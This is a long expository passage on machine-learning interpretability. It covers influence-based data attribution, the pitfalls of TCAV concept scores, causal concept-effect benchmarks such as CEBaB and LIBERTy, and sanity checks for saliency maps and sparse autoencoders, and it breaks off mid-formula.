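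The answer to an arithmetic question is also unlikely to appear among the top examples. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. The answers to factual questions appeared in the top 500 documents for 55% of queries with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For mathematical questions, the figures were 7% and zero. Many of the top documents for these questions explained a method. When the larger model calculated the slope of a line, its top 100 always included a document with the formula or code for the calculation. It would be odd to treat the missing answers as a failure of the ranking, since a model that can calculate doesn't need to have seen the answer.

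Lists of influential examples are only suggestive without retraining. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used retraining to test such lists for grammar. They trained five small language models on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and calculated influence scores for 15 grammatical phenomena. For each phenomenon, they selected the 60,000 most influential sentences that did not directly contain it. They then retrained the models without these sentences, keeping the starting parameters and data order the same.

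Removing the selected sentences lowered accuracy more than removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency. This happened for every phenomenon in all five models, with a median extra drop of about 12 percentage points. Removing the 60,000 sentences that BM25 ranked highest also lowered accuracy less than removing the selected sentences. Removing the sentences selected for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points, but on others by only 0.3.

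The selected sentences shared only slightly more words with the queries than random ones did, but were typically 4.7 times as likely to meet the structural conditions that defined the phenomenon. Direct evidence never made up more than 34% of the 60,000 highest-scoring sentences, and its median share was under 6%. If both teams defined the properties the same way, most of these sentences would count as misses under Sindlinger and colleagues' measure.

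Some of Dai and colleagues' "indirect" evidence is quite direct. One of their phenomena concerns reflexives whose subject contains a relative clause, as in "patients who can sell some couch didn't investigate themselves". The sentence "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves" counts as indirect because it has no relative clause, while Sindlinger and colleagues would count it as containing the relevant property. The definition of another phenomenon covers only nouns on a fixed list, so "those products" is indirect evidence for the rule behind "those sketches". Dai and colleagues didn't check by hand how many direct examples were counted as indirect.

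The experiment also tests 60,000 sentences at once, so it can't show that any particular sentence in a top ten mattered. The largest drops in accuracy were generally for phenomena the models had barely learned, where accuracy may depend on superficial patterns in the test sentences. Still, the result makes it unsafe to count every influential example that lacks the relevant grammatical property as an error. The result is less relevant to facts. A model can learn a grammar rule from thousands of loosely related sentences, but sentences that mention Warsaw and not Poland can at best help it guess that Warsaw is the capital of Poland.

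## How concept scores are computed and what can distort them

Many of the problems with Kim and colleagues' method, TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), arise when an analyst chooses the examples and turns them into a concept vector, before calculating a score.

### TCAV step by step

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether stripes matter when an image classifier labels photos "zebra".

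1. Make the concept vector from striped photos and random ones, which together form the probe dataset. If f(x) stands for a layer's activations on photo x, the linear classifier labels a photo "striped" when w · f(x) + b is above zero. Scaling w to length 1 gives the concept vector, v.
2. For every zebra photo, calculate the directional derivative, which is the rate at which the zebra score rises as the activations move along v:

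S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

3. Count the positive results:

TCAV score = number of zebra photos with S(x) > 0 / number of zebra photos

4. Repeat the procedure with new random photos, and test whether the scores differ from those of random vectors.

In step 2, h is the network's score for "zebra" as a function of the layer's activations, and ∇h is its gradient with respect to them. A TCAV score near 1 suggests that stripes push almost every zebra photo towards "zebra", and a score near 0 suggests that they push almost every one away from it. A score near 0.5 suggests that stripes don't push the photos in a consistent direction.

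For step 4, Kim and colleagues typically made 500 runs and used a t-test to check whether the average score differed from 0.5. In *Explaining Explainability* (2024), a detailed study of how TCAV can mislead, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues usually trained 30 vectors per concept. They compared the scores with those of vectors trained to separate two random sets of photos. The scores of these random vectors were often very close to 0.5 on average.

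The choice of layer also affects the score. If the network does only linear calculations after the chosen layer, the gradient is the same for every photo, and so is S(x). The TCAV score for a single vector must then be exactly 0 or 1. Nicolson and colleagues avoid such layers, but the simple arithmetic makes these layers useful for a worked example.

### A vector that mixes two concepts

Suppose a layer has only two activations, the first rising with stripes and the second with redness. The network's score for "fire engine" depends only on redness, so the gradient of that score is (0, 1).

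The analyst's striped photos include many red-and-white awnings. Activations average (0.9, 0.8) for the striped photos and (0.1, 0.2) for the random ones. Instead of training a classifier, the analyst can simply subtract the random average from the striped average, which gives a "stripes" vector of (0.8, 0.6). The directional derivative is 0 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 0.6 for every fire engine, so the TCAV score is 1. The analyst would wrongly conclude that stripes help the network recognise every fire engine.

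The table shows how the result depends on the photos. The network is the same in every row.

| Striped photos, compared with the random ones | "Stripes" vector | Derivative | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much redder | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.6 | 1 |
| Equally red | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Very slightly redder | (1, 0.01) | 0.01 | 1 |
| Very slightly less red | (1, −0.01) | −0.01 | 0 |

The random-vector test doesn't catch the error in the top row. Vectors made from random photos point towards or away from red by chance, so their scores average about 0.5. The "stripes" vector scores 1 in every run, because the analyst replaces the random photos each time but keeps the same striped ones. The difference between the "stripes" scores and the random scores is therefore highly significant.

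The test can show that the vector behaves differently from one made from random photos. At one layer of an image network, Kim and colleagues found "dotted" vectors with high scores for "zebra", and the test eliminated them. But a significant result doesn't show which property of the concept photos produced the score, or that the effect is large. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, then over 500 runs an average of only 0.53 is more than three standard errors from 0.5.

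### Entanglement in trained networks

Nicolson and colleagues call this mixing of concepts entanglement. They studied it with Elements, a set of artificial images that each contain four objects. Every object has a colour, a shape and a texture, and the classes are combinations such as "striped triangles". The researchers choose which combinations occur, so they know which concepts define each class.

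For the class "striped triangles", a network trained on images in which all the combinations were equally common had high scores in several layers for only the "stripes" and "triangle" vectors. Another network, trained on images in which only triangles could be red, also had a high score for "red", although colour isn't part of the class's definition.

Nicolson and colleagues think the second network probably didn't use redness, because it correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles. They blame the overlap between the "red" and "triangle" vectors. But the network could have treated red as extra evidence of a triangle without making a mistake, because every red object in these images was a triangle.

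Cosine similarity measures the overlap between concept vectors. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. In a third version of the images, red objects were always triangles and triangles were always red. The "red" and "triangle" vectors were almost as similar to each other as two "red" vectors from different runs. Vectors for colours that exclude each other often had negative similarity, so a step towards "red" was also a step away from "blue" and "green".

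Nicolson and colleagues recommend comparing the vectors of related concepts to see whether they overlap as expected. They also caution that a high score may come from a correlated concept. In the fire-engine example, the "stripes" vector has a similarity of 0.6 with a pure redness vector. This would be a clear warning, but the analyst would see it only after thinking to make a redness vector.

*Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for separating the vectors of correlated concepts. In photographs of celebrities, for example, beards and neckties both appear mostly on men, so the vectors for "beard" and "necktie" point in similar directions. The method trains all the concept vectors together and penalizes pairs that aren't perpendicular. After training, the vectors were almost perpendicular and still distinguished photos with each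 concept from photos without it nearly as well as before.

However, perpendicular vectors can still point the wrong way. In the fire-engine example, (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8) are perpendicular, but if the first is the "stripes" vector, the derivative along it is still 0.6. Erogullari and colleagues acknowledge that too strong a penalty would probably produce perpendicular vectors that no longer represent the concepts.

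Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, argue that the underlying mistake is to analyse one concept at a time. Their method, ICON, takes a list of concepts and the outcome the network predicts, and calculates how much of the variation in a layer's activations each one explains. When several could explain the same variation, ICON assigns it to the one that contributes most.

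Researchers tested ICON on a skin-cancer classifier by inserting a microscope-lens artefact, which the classifier had never seen in training, into some of the test images. They made the artefact increasingly common in the melanoma images, raising its correlation with melanoma from 0.30 to 0.94. At every correlation level, ICON gave the artefact less than 1% of the importance in the last two layers. The share from a linear probe rose with the correlation, to as much as 12%, and scores based on concept vectors stayed high.

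The test is good evidence that correlations in the probe dataset can inflate a score. It is less certain that the right score was zero, since a network can react to something absent from its training data. ICON assumes that the network represents concepts along straight directions. It can't identify a concept that is missing from the list, although it reports how much variation the list leaves unexplained. Its rule for shared variation is a convention, and if a network uses two correlated concepts, the weaker one may get too little credit. Rane and colleagues advise users to confirm ICON's findings with separate tests.

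### Detecting a concept and changing it

The linear classifier in step 1 can produce a misleading vector even from well-chosen photos. Suppose a layer's first activation is the sum of stripes and brightness, and its second is brightness alone. The best way to detect stripes is to subtract the second from the first, so the classifier learns a vector in the direction (1, −1). But adding stripes to a photo changes only the first activation, which moves the activations in the direction (1, 0).

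Now suppose the class score depends only on brightness, which the second activation represents. The gradient is (0, 1), and the derivative along the classifier's vector, scaled to length 1, is −0.71. The TCAV score is therefore 0, which suggests that stripes lower the class score even though they have no effect on it.

*Navigating Neural Space* (2022) attributes this problem to "distractor" signals, which are unrelated to the concept but help a classifier separate the examples. It proposes pattern-based vectors, which describe how the activations change when the concept is present. For a concept that is either present or absent, this vector is the average activation with the concept minus the average without it. If the striped and random photos are equally bright on average, the result is (1, 0) and the derivative is correctly zero.

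Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, likewise give each concept both a decoding direction for detecting it and an encoding direction along which the network writes it into the activations. A sensitivity test such as TCAV should use the encoding direction, because such a test measures what happens when the concept changes.

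However, subtracting averages captures every average difference between the two sets of photos, including the redness of the awnings. A classifier might have ignored redness if stripes alone were enough to separate the photos. The pattern-based method therefore corrects one distortion but can be more prone to entanglement.

### Layers that disagree

A TCAV score applies to a single layer, and Nicolson and colleagues found that the conclusion about whether a network uses a concept can depend on which layer the analyst picks. For one class in Elements, "cross" appeared to have a positive influence in one layer and a negative influence in the next. In a network trained on ordinary photographs, "striped" seemed to favour "tiger" and "leopard" in a late layer, while earlier layers showed no sensitivity to it. The layers did contain the concepts, because the linear classifiers were over 93% accurate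 for shapes in Elements and over 96% accurate for stripes in the photographs.

They also proved that vectors in two layers can be equivalent only under a strict condition. Equivalence here means that a step along one vector always has the same effect on the network as a step along the other. For this to hold, the calculation between the layers must be linear, apart from a part that repeats exactly with every step along the first vector. Real networks are unlikely to meet this condition. They suggested that the vectors differ in their effects because different layers represent different aspects of a concept. When they generated images to match the "car" vectors, the images for early layers showed box-like shapes and those for later layers showed recognisable sections of cars.

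To see how often layers disagree, they calculated a consistency score for each concept and class:

consistency = |2 × (share of layers with a TCAV score above the random average − 0.5)|

The measure of agreement between layers is 1 if all the layers are on the same side of the random average and 0 if they split evenly. A split of six layers against two gives 0.5. The average was 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for the photographs, so layers mostly agreed. But 23% of the cases in Elements and 14% of those in the photographs scored 0.5 or less.

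One remedy is to calculate scores for several layers instead of one. This reveals disagreement between layers but doesn't resolve it. *GCAV* (2025) uses a single concept vector across layers. That gives one answer, but if the layers represent different aspects of the concept, it hides a difference the analyst might want to know about.

### Where the concept appears

Many image networks keep separate activations for different regions of the picture, so a concept vector has a separate part for each region. If the stripes in the example photos are always on the left, the vector will mostly represent stripes on the left.

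Nicolson and colleagues demonstrated this with a class called "striped triangles on the left". Vectors made from examples with stripes on the left had high scores, while those made from examples with stripes on the right often scored no differently from random vectors. These scores were reasonable, since location was part of the class. But someone whose examples mostly had stripes on the right could label the vector "stripes" and wrongly conclude that the network ignores stripes.

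To address this, they measure the length of each region's part of the vector and plot the lengths as a heat map. A vector that doesn't depend on location gives a fairly even map. They averaged the maps over many vectors because each choice of random photos adds its own pattern. Researchers can also use this effect to check whether a network responds to a concept the same way wherever it appears, by making separate vectors for the left and right.

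### The skin-lesion case

All these problems can occur in a single application. An earlier medical study used concept vectors in skin-cancer diagnosis, but its data weren't public, so Nicolson and colleagues set up a similar case. They trained a network to recognise melanoma, then made vectors for features that doctors look for, such as regular or irregular streaks. They also made vectors for three things that shouldn't matter: rulers, dark corners and dark borders.

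The linear classifiers for the medical features were only 50–65% accurate with random images as the negative examples. Using images that doctors had labelled as lacking the feature raised their accuracy to 60–75%. The TCAV scores looked reassuring with both kinds of negative example, because many agreed across layers and irregular features had high scores for melanoma, as a doctor would expect.

The vectors themselves were less reassuring, because those with opposite meanings were often the most similar when the negative examples were images without the feature. "Regular vascular structures" had a similarity of 0.11 with "irregular vascular structures" and zero or less with every other concept. This pattern disappeared with random negative examples. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that the shared set of negative examples caused it. A vector that separates lesions with regular vessels from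 lesions with no visible vessels may largely represent the presence of vessels.

They concluded that neither set of medical scores was meaningful. A similarity of 0.11 is weak evidence by itself, but the classifiers' low accuracy supports the same conclusion. The scores had seemed plausible because they agreed with medical knowledge, but that agreement wasn't enough to make them trustworthy.

The vectors for the irrelevant features were better, with classifier accuracy of 80–90%, but the results were still unclear. Scores at one layer suggested that a ruler made a melanoma prediction more likely, while scores at another suggested the opposite. The two classifiers differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point, so there was no good reason to prefer either layer. The heat maps for "dark borders" showed that its vectors responded mainly to the top of the image. Randomly flipping the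 example images made the classifiers more accurate but barely evened out the maps.

### Choosing the probe dataset

The skin-lesion case shows that the negative examples can matter a lot, even though the analyst defines the concept by choosing the positive ones. *Concept activation vectors* (Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that a vector can depend heavily on the negative examples, and that someone could exploit this to manipulate it. Changing the whole probe dataset can also have a large effect. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) reviews earlier research showing that vectors for the same concept can have low cosine similarity when they come from different datasets.

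Tampering with the positive examples can also distort the score. In an experiment in *GCAV*, small changes to the photos of dots shifted their activations towards those of striped photos. The TCAV score of "dotted" for "zebra" rose from 0.52 to 0.96 in one layer. Averaged over layers, the score rose by 62% with ordinary vectors and still rose by 43% with the single vector that *GCAV* proposes.

The fire-engine table suggests matching the two sets of photos on everything except the concept, as a precaution. Kim and colleagues offer another option, the relative concept vector, which separates stripes from related textures such as dots instead of from random photos. This tests the narrower question of whether the network associates the class more with stripes than with the alternatives.

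### Counting signs and ignoring size

TCAV uses only the sign of each derivative. In the fire-engine table, derivatives of 0.6 and 0.01 both give a score of 1, while −0.01 gives a score of 0. A derivative of zero counts as not positive, so a concept with no influence can get the same score as one that always counts against the class. Kim and colleagues note that a different measure could take the size of the derivatives into account.

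Counting signs also makes the score unstable. Wenkmann and Garreau studied how results vary when an analyst keeps the same concept examples but draws new random ones. They proved that, under mild conditions, the variance of the concept vector falls in inverse proportion to the number of random examples. They found the same pattern in experiments with images, tables, text and combined image-and-text models, but the variance of the TCAV score usually stopped falling at some point. They attribute this mainly to inputs whose derivative is close to zero. With more photos, the last two rows of the table might have derivatives of 0.001 and −0.001, but the scores would still be 1 and 0.

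Wenkmann and Garreau recommend dividing the random examples into several moderately sized sets, calculating a TCAV score with each and averaging the scores. If the analyst needs the vector itself, for example to change a model's behaviour, they recommend using one large set and taking the difference between the averages.

Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, disagree about splitting the examples. Smaller sets give noisier vectors, which pull the average score towards 0.5. They would use all the examples for one vector and replace the count of positive signs with a smoother score:

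α-TCAV score = average of Φ(S(x) / τ(x))

Here τ(x) is the standard deviation of S(x) caused by the choice of examples, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1. A positive derivative much larger than τ(x) counts as almost 1, and a derivative of zero counts as 0.5. If the errors follow a normal distribution, each term can be read as the probability that the true derivative is positive. The paper also proves that, under a similar assumption, a version with a gentler slope has the same average as the split-and-average method and no greater variance.

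This fixes the instability but doesn't measure the size of an effect. A derivative of 0.01 with an uncertainty of 0.02 counts as 0.69. With a hundred times as many examples, the uncertainty would fall to about 0.002 and the same derivative would count as almost 1, as would a derivative of 0.6. To measure how much stripes matter, an analyst could report the average derivative instead, but its size depends on the scale of the layer's activations, which makes layers hard to compare. Changing the stripes in the photos and measuring the network's response gives an answer in units of the output.

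## Testing concept scores by changing the concept

One way to check concept scores is to compare them with the causal concept effect, the average change in a model's output when the concept changes. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder and colleagues, 2019) introduced it as a measure of how much a concept matters to a model.

The researchers demonstrated this with a network that classified pictures of a single coloured bar as horizontal or vertical. In one version, 60% of the horizontal bars and 40% of the vertical ones were red. A program drew the pictures, so the researchers could switch a bar's colour without changing anything else. This changed the network's output by 0.00 on average, yet colour had a TCAV score of 0.76. The two numbers are on different scales, but an analyst who saw 0.76 would probably conclude that colour mattered.

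### Effects on one input and on a population

For a single CV, the effect of changing a concept is

individual effect = f(x′) − f(x)

where x is the original CV, x′ is the CV the same applicant would have written if the concept had been different, and f gives the classifier's probability for each verdict. Suppose the probabilities of "not recommended", "potential hire" and "recommended" go from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). The individual effect is then (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1).

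The causal concept effect describes a whole population:

causal concept effect = E[f(X) | do(C = c′)] − E[f(X) | do(C = c)]

E is an average over inputs, and "do" means setting the concept C to a value instead of selecting inputs that already have it. Selecting can mislead because, if men's CVs score higher than women's on average, the classifier may be responding to gender or to any other difference between the groups.

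### Confounders and mediators

A tester constructing x′ has to decide what else should change along with the concept. In Toker and colleagues' causal model for CVs, gender affects education, and education affects the rating. Education is therefore a mediator, and the total effect of changing an applicant's gender includes the effect of any resulting change in education.

Education is a confounder because it affects both the concept being tested, work experience, and the rating. Educated applicants tend to have more experience and also get better ratings for their education. To measure the effect of experience, a tester must keep education fixed.

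A total effect doesn't show that a classifier responds to gender itself. Gender has no direct influence on the correct rating in this causal model, but changing gender shifts the probabilities of the three ratings by a total of 0.37, out of a possible 2. A classifier that learned the correct rule and ignored every mention of gender would show a similar effect. An engineer looking for discrimination would also need the direct effect, the change in output when gender changes but education stays the same.

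### Reviews rewritten by people

Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, obtained their reference by paying people to rewrite restaurant reviews. A worker might turn praise for the lobster into a complaint without changing the remarks about the waiter. The workers started with 2,299 reviews and edited what they said about food, service, ambiance or noise, producing a collection of 15,089 texts. Five people then labelled each text. For 99% of the edits, a majority agreed that the text now expressed the intended opinion.

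The researchers trained BERT to predict a review's star rating and measured how its predictions changed when the review described good food or service instead of bad. Changing the food from bad to good raised the prediction by 1.90 stars, close to the 1.84-star rise in human ratings. Changing the service raised it by 1.42 stars, compared with 0.98 for human ratings. A faithful explanation of BERT should give the effect of service as 1.42 stars, even though this is larger than the effect on human ratings.

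Most of the explanation methods did worse than a simple form of matching. To estimate the effect of better food, matching finds a real review that praises the food and has the same opinions on everything else, then subtracts the model's output on the original review from its output on the match. The researchers scored each method's predicted direction of change by cosine distance, which is 0 for the right direction and averages about 1 for random guesses. For BERT, matching scored 0.61, a version of TCAV adapted to individual reviews scored 1.00, and ConceptSHAP, which divides credit among concepts using Shapley values, scored 1.11.

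The comparison put TCAV and ConceptSHAP at a disadvantage because neither received the new value of the concept. Without information about whether the food got better or worse, a method can't reliably predict whether the rating will rise or fall. But analysts who use TCAV to forecast the effect of a particular change face the same problem.

Human editing also adds noise. In 176 cases, two edits of the same review had the same goal, and the human ratings of the two versions usually differed by at most one star. Abraham and colleagues consider this minor, and it matters little for an average over hundreds of reviews. But removing praise for the service lowered ratings by only 0.53 stars on average, so an effect of that size in a single review could come from the editor's choice of words.

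### Pairs generated from a causal model

Toker and colleagues avoid human editing in LIBERTy by specifying how every text comes about. Each attribute of an applicant is a number, calculated from the attributes that influence it plus random noise, which stands for everything the model leaves out. Two of the equations are:

education = round(0.4 × (race + age + gender) + noise)

rating = round(0.3 × (education + volunteering + certificates + experience) + noise)

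The marketing applicant has the codes 0 for race, 1 for her age group and 0 for gender. Suppose her noise values are 0.05 for education, 0.1 for both socioeconomic status and experience, and 0 for the rating. A counterfactual in which she is a man takes three steps:

1. Keep everything that was particular to her, including the noise values, the outline of her CV and a short character sketch with her motivation and skills. The researchers recorded all of this when they generated the original.
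2. Set gender to 1, which stands for male.
3. Recalculate every attribute that depends on gender, directly or indirectly, and have GPT-4o write a new CV from the updated list.

| Attribute | Original | After changing gender |
|---|---|---|
| Education | 0.45, rounds to 0 (high school) | 0.85, rounds to 1 (bachelor's degree) |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.35, rounds to 0 (low) | 0.80, rounds to 1 (medium) |
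| Work experience | 0.60, rounds to 1 (6–10 years) | 0.90, rounds to 1 (6–10 years) |
| Correct rating | 0.30, rounds to 0 (not recommended) | 0.60, rounds to 1 (potential hire) |

The new CV therefore describes a man with a degree and a medium socioeconomic background. The difference between the classifier's outputs for the two CVs is the reference for the individual effect. GPT-4o always picks the most probable next word, so random variation in its writing doesn't add to the difference.

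### Scoring the explanations

An explanation method sees the original text and the proposed change, and predicts the effect. LIBERTy scores the prediction in two ways.

Error distance is the average of three measures: the cosine distance between the predicted and actual effects, the straight-line distance between them, and the difference in their lengths. Suppose the actual effect is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1) and a method predicts exactly half of it. The direction is right, so the cosine distance is 0. The other two measures are both 0.19, so the error distance is 0.12. A prediction of the right size in the opposite direction would score 0.92.

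Order-faithfulness compares two changes to the same text and checks whether the method correctly predicts which one has the higher effect on each output. Suppose more experience changes the probabilities of "not recommended", "potential hire" and "recommended" by (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1), and a new certificate changes them by (−0.1, 0.05, 0.05). If a method gives the first change the scores (−3, 1, 2) and the second (−1, 2, −1), it orders them correctly for "not recommended" and "recommended" but not for "potential hire", so its order-faithfulness is 0.67. Guessing would score about 0.5 if there were no ties. Because only the order counts, the measure also works for methods whose scores aren't in units of probability.

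### Results on LIBERTy

The benchmark has three datasets: the CVs, interviews with nurses about their work, and medical forum posts. Models predict workplace violence from the interviews and a disease from the forum posts. Toker and colleagues tested eight explanation methods on five models. They fine-tuned three smaller models for each task and gave the other two, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o, only instructions.

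Five of the methods use matching. They search a set of 500 texts for the three most similar ones that already have the new concept value, and differ in how they measure similarity. Another method has the language model Gemini-1.5-Pro rewrite the text. Linear erasure removes from the activations everything that a linear classifier could use to detect the concept, then measures how the output changes. The table shows averages over models and datasets.

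| Method | Error distance (lower is better) | Order-faithfulness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Matching by an encoder fine-tuned on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching by predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching by predicted concept values | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching by a general sentence encoder | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching by an encoder without fine-tuning | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Counterfactuals written by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |
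| Linear erasure (disease posts only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The best method used a fine-tuned DeBERTa as its encoder, which gave it an advantage in explaining one of the five models, also a fine-tuned DeBERTa. On that model, it had an error distance of 0.16 and an order-faithfulness of 0.88. On GPT-4o, the figures were 0.48 and 0.70, only slightly better than the 0.52 and 0.68 for matching by concept probabilities. Results for other large commercial models will probably be closer to the GPT-4o figures.

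Linear erasure can only estimate the effect of removing a concept. Removal makes sense for a symptom but not for age or gender, so the researchers used it only on the disease posts and the three fine-tuned models. An older form of erasure had done well on CEBaB's BERT model, with a cosine distance of 0.59, but it scored 1.00 on GPT-2, which is no better than guessing.

The eighth method combines ConceptSHAP with TCAV's concept vectors. It ranks concepts by their importance to the model as a whole, so the researchers compared its ranking with the order of the causal concept effects. The score is the share of concept pairs that the two rankings put in the same order. Across the three fine-tuned models, the method averaged 0.44 for workplace violence, 0.33 for disease and 0.45 for CVs. Matching by the fine-tuned encoder averaged 0.92, 0.86 and 0.85 on the same models.

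Guessing would put about half the pairs in the right order, so ConceptSHAP's rankings were no better than guessing here. With only seven or eight concepts per dataset, the scores are too uncertain to show that the rankings were worse. Part of the problem may be that ConceptSHAP measures how much a concept contributes to a model's accuracy, which can differ from how much the output changes when the concept changes. ConceptSHAP also depends on concept vectors, which can mix correlated concepts.

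### Why rewriting does well on one benchmark and badly on the other

*Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (2023) found that, on CEBaB, texts rewritten by language models gave better estimates than matching did. Matching gives the better estimates on LIBERTy.

Toker and colleagues attribute this to how each benchmark produces its reference texts. For CEBaB, workers edited short reviews, changing as little as possible. A language model asked to change one concept does much the same, so its text resembles the reference. In LIBERTy, equations determine what else changes with a concept, so changing gender may also change education and status. Gemini doesn't have these equations and has to guess the other changes, while matching draws on texts generated from the equations.

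The choice of instructions doesn't explain the gap. Gemini's instructions named the confounders to keep fixed and the mediators that could change. The researchers call these the best of the four sets they tried on the CVs, but in their own results another set had a slightly higher order-faithfulness, 0.58 instead of 0.54. Even 0.58 is well below what matching achieved.

LIBERTy concludes that human-written references test how well a method imitates human editing. That is too harsh on CEBaB, since the change in the model's output between two reviews is real whoever wrote them. The argument also applies to LIBERTy, where matching benefits from a collection of texts that GPT-4o wrote in the same way as the references. Each benchmark favours methods whose texts resemble its own, because the two differ on what would change in a text if the concept changed. The choice of reference should therefore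 depend on the question. CEBaB's edits suit testing how a model reacts when one statement in a text changes, and LIBERTy's suit tests that include the consequences of the change.

### The objection to an artificial reference

LIBERTy's texts are synthetic, and its causal models are simplified. In the CV equations, education rises in equal steps from Black to Hispanic to White to Asian applicants, and again from women to men. The researchers took general tendencies from US labour statistics but chose the numbers themselves. A critic could say that success in this setting is little evidence of how well explanations work for real hiring systems.

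Toker and colleagues reply that faithfulness concerns the model, not the labour market, and that testing it requires only precise changes to the input and a record of how the model responds. They add that language models now write a growing share of real text. They also had 13 people check samples of the data. On average, these readers rated the texts 4.85 out of 5 for fluency and the counterfactuals 4.44 for plausibility.

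The reply answers the charge that the equations are unrealistic, because a model's response to a CV is a fact about the model. It is less convincing on whether the ranking of methods would hold elsewhere, because the equations determine which attributes change together, and so how large the reference effects are and how easy it is to find a good match. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) makes the related point that the chosen causal model and list of concepts limit what a reader can conclude from an explanation.

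The texts themselves introduce errors. Readers could find or infer only 84.7% of the intended attributes in the CVs, compared with 97.9% in the interviews and 100% in the disease posts, so some changes may be missing from the text given to the classifier. GPT-4o can also change unrelated sentences when it rewrites a text, as it did in the marketing applicant's second CV. The individual effects are exact, as the researchers call them, only if this rewording counts as part of the concept's effect. Having GPT-4o write several versions of a CV with the same attributes would show how much rewording alone changes the classifier's output.

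### Changing concepts in images

Photographs are harder to edit than text. Goyal and colleagues trained a network to generate images from a list of properties, then produced pairs that differed in only one property. In a version of the bars test where 99% of horizontal bars and 1% of vertical ones were red, the true effect of colour was 0.58. Pairs generated from scratch gave an estimate of 0.59, but generating recoloured versions of existing pictures gave 0.30. The generator can also learn the correlation the tester wants to remove, for example by adding a car whenever it draws a bicycle.

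A cruder method is to hide parts of the image. In *ConceptSMILE*, Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues (2026) tested two systems that report whether a photograph of the retina shows lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The systems were MedSAM, which outlines structures in medical images, and Qwen2.5-VL, a language model that also accepts images. The researchers divided each of 40 photographs into about seven regions and blacked out 50 different combinations of them.

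Faithfulness here is the correlation between the share of a concept's region that a mask affected and how much the system's response for that concept changed. The table gives the range over four sets of ten photographs each.

| Concept | MedSAM | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Lesions | 0.41 to 0.62 | 0.18 to 0.45 |
| Blood vessels | 0.13 to 0.50 | 0.58 to 0.71 |
| Optic disc | 0.31 to 0.49 | 0.17 to 0.38 |

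Qwen2.5-VL's reports of vessels followed the visible evidence fairly well, while its reports of lesions often didn't. MedSAM did better on lesions than on vessels in all four collections, although only three of its twelve correlations were statistically significant. A single faithfulness score for either system would hide these differences.

The high correlations for vessels may partly reflect general damage to the image, because vessels spread across most of the retina and a mask that hides more of them usually blacks out more of the picture. Mollapour and colleagues acknowledge that their masks can look unrealistic and that the correlations don't prove causation. Their test also covers only the step from image to concept. It can show that a report of lesions depends on the part of the photograph where the lesions are, but not whether the lesions affected a diagnosis. Testing that would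 require changing the lesions and seeing whether the diagnosis changes.

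## Testing explanations against random controls

A random control checks an explanation's score without requiring anyone to edit inputs by hand. Researchers replace something learned in training with random numbers, then score the explanation again. If the score stays about the same, it wasn't measuring what the model or the method had learned. TCAV's comparison with random vectors is one such control.

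Suppose an explanation of the marketing applicant's rejection highlights "high school" and "nine years". An engineer then resets the classifier's parameters to random values, and the explanation still highlights the same words. The highlights must come from the CV or the explanation method, because the reset erased what the classifier had learned about hiring.

### The saliency-map test

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues introduced this test for saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to an image classifier. Their simplest example is f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its gradient is (w₁, w₂), so a gradient-based explanation changes whenever the parameters change. For a real network, they randomised the parameters all at once, one layer at a time, or cumulatively through the layers, and compared the maps before and after. In a second test, they trained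 a network on shuffled labels and compared its maps with those of a normally trained one.

Two popular methods, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, failed because their maps were independent of the model's parameters and training data, according to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024). A map that only traces the edges in a photo would fail in the same way, although it would look sensible to a person.

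Later work questioned the test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the result depends on the images and the task. If every photo contains a single object, a trained network and a random one may both produce maps that highlight it. The paper therefore used images with two objects, such as a shape and a digit, and trained a separate model to recognise each. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the result also depends on how the tester randomises the parameters, and suggested that random parameters can make gradients noisier, which could be enough to make two maps differ.

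Passing a parameter randomisation test is weak evidence that an explanation method describes the model correctly. The test can expose a method that ignores the model's parameters, but a method that turned them into a meaningless pattern would also pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that its maps changed a lot after randomisation, and takes this as a sign that they show what the model responds to. The change shows only that the maps depend on the parameters.

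### How a sparse autoencoder rebuilds activations

Researchers have since applied random controls to sparse autoencoders. An autoencoder takes a list of activations x and calculates

z = f(Wx + c)

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + b

The first line is the encoder. It produces one number, called a latent, for each direction in the dictionary, and the function f sets most of them to zero. The second line is the decoder, which adds up the dictionary directions d₁ to dₘ in proportion to their latents. W, c, b and the directions are all learned. In the original design, training minimises the average of

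‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + … + |zₘ|)

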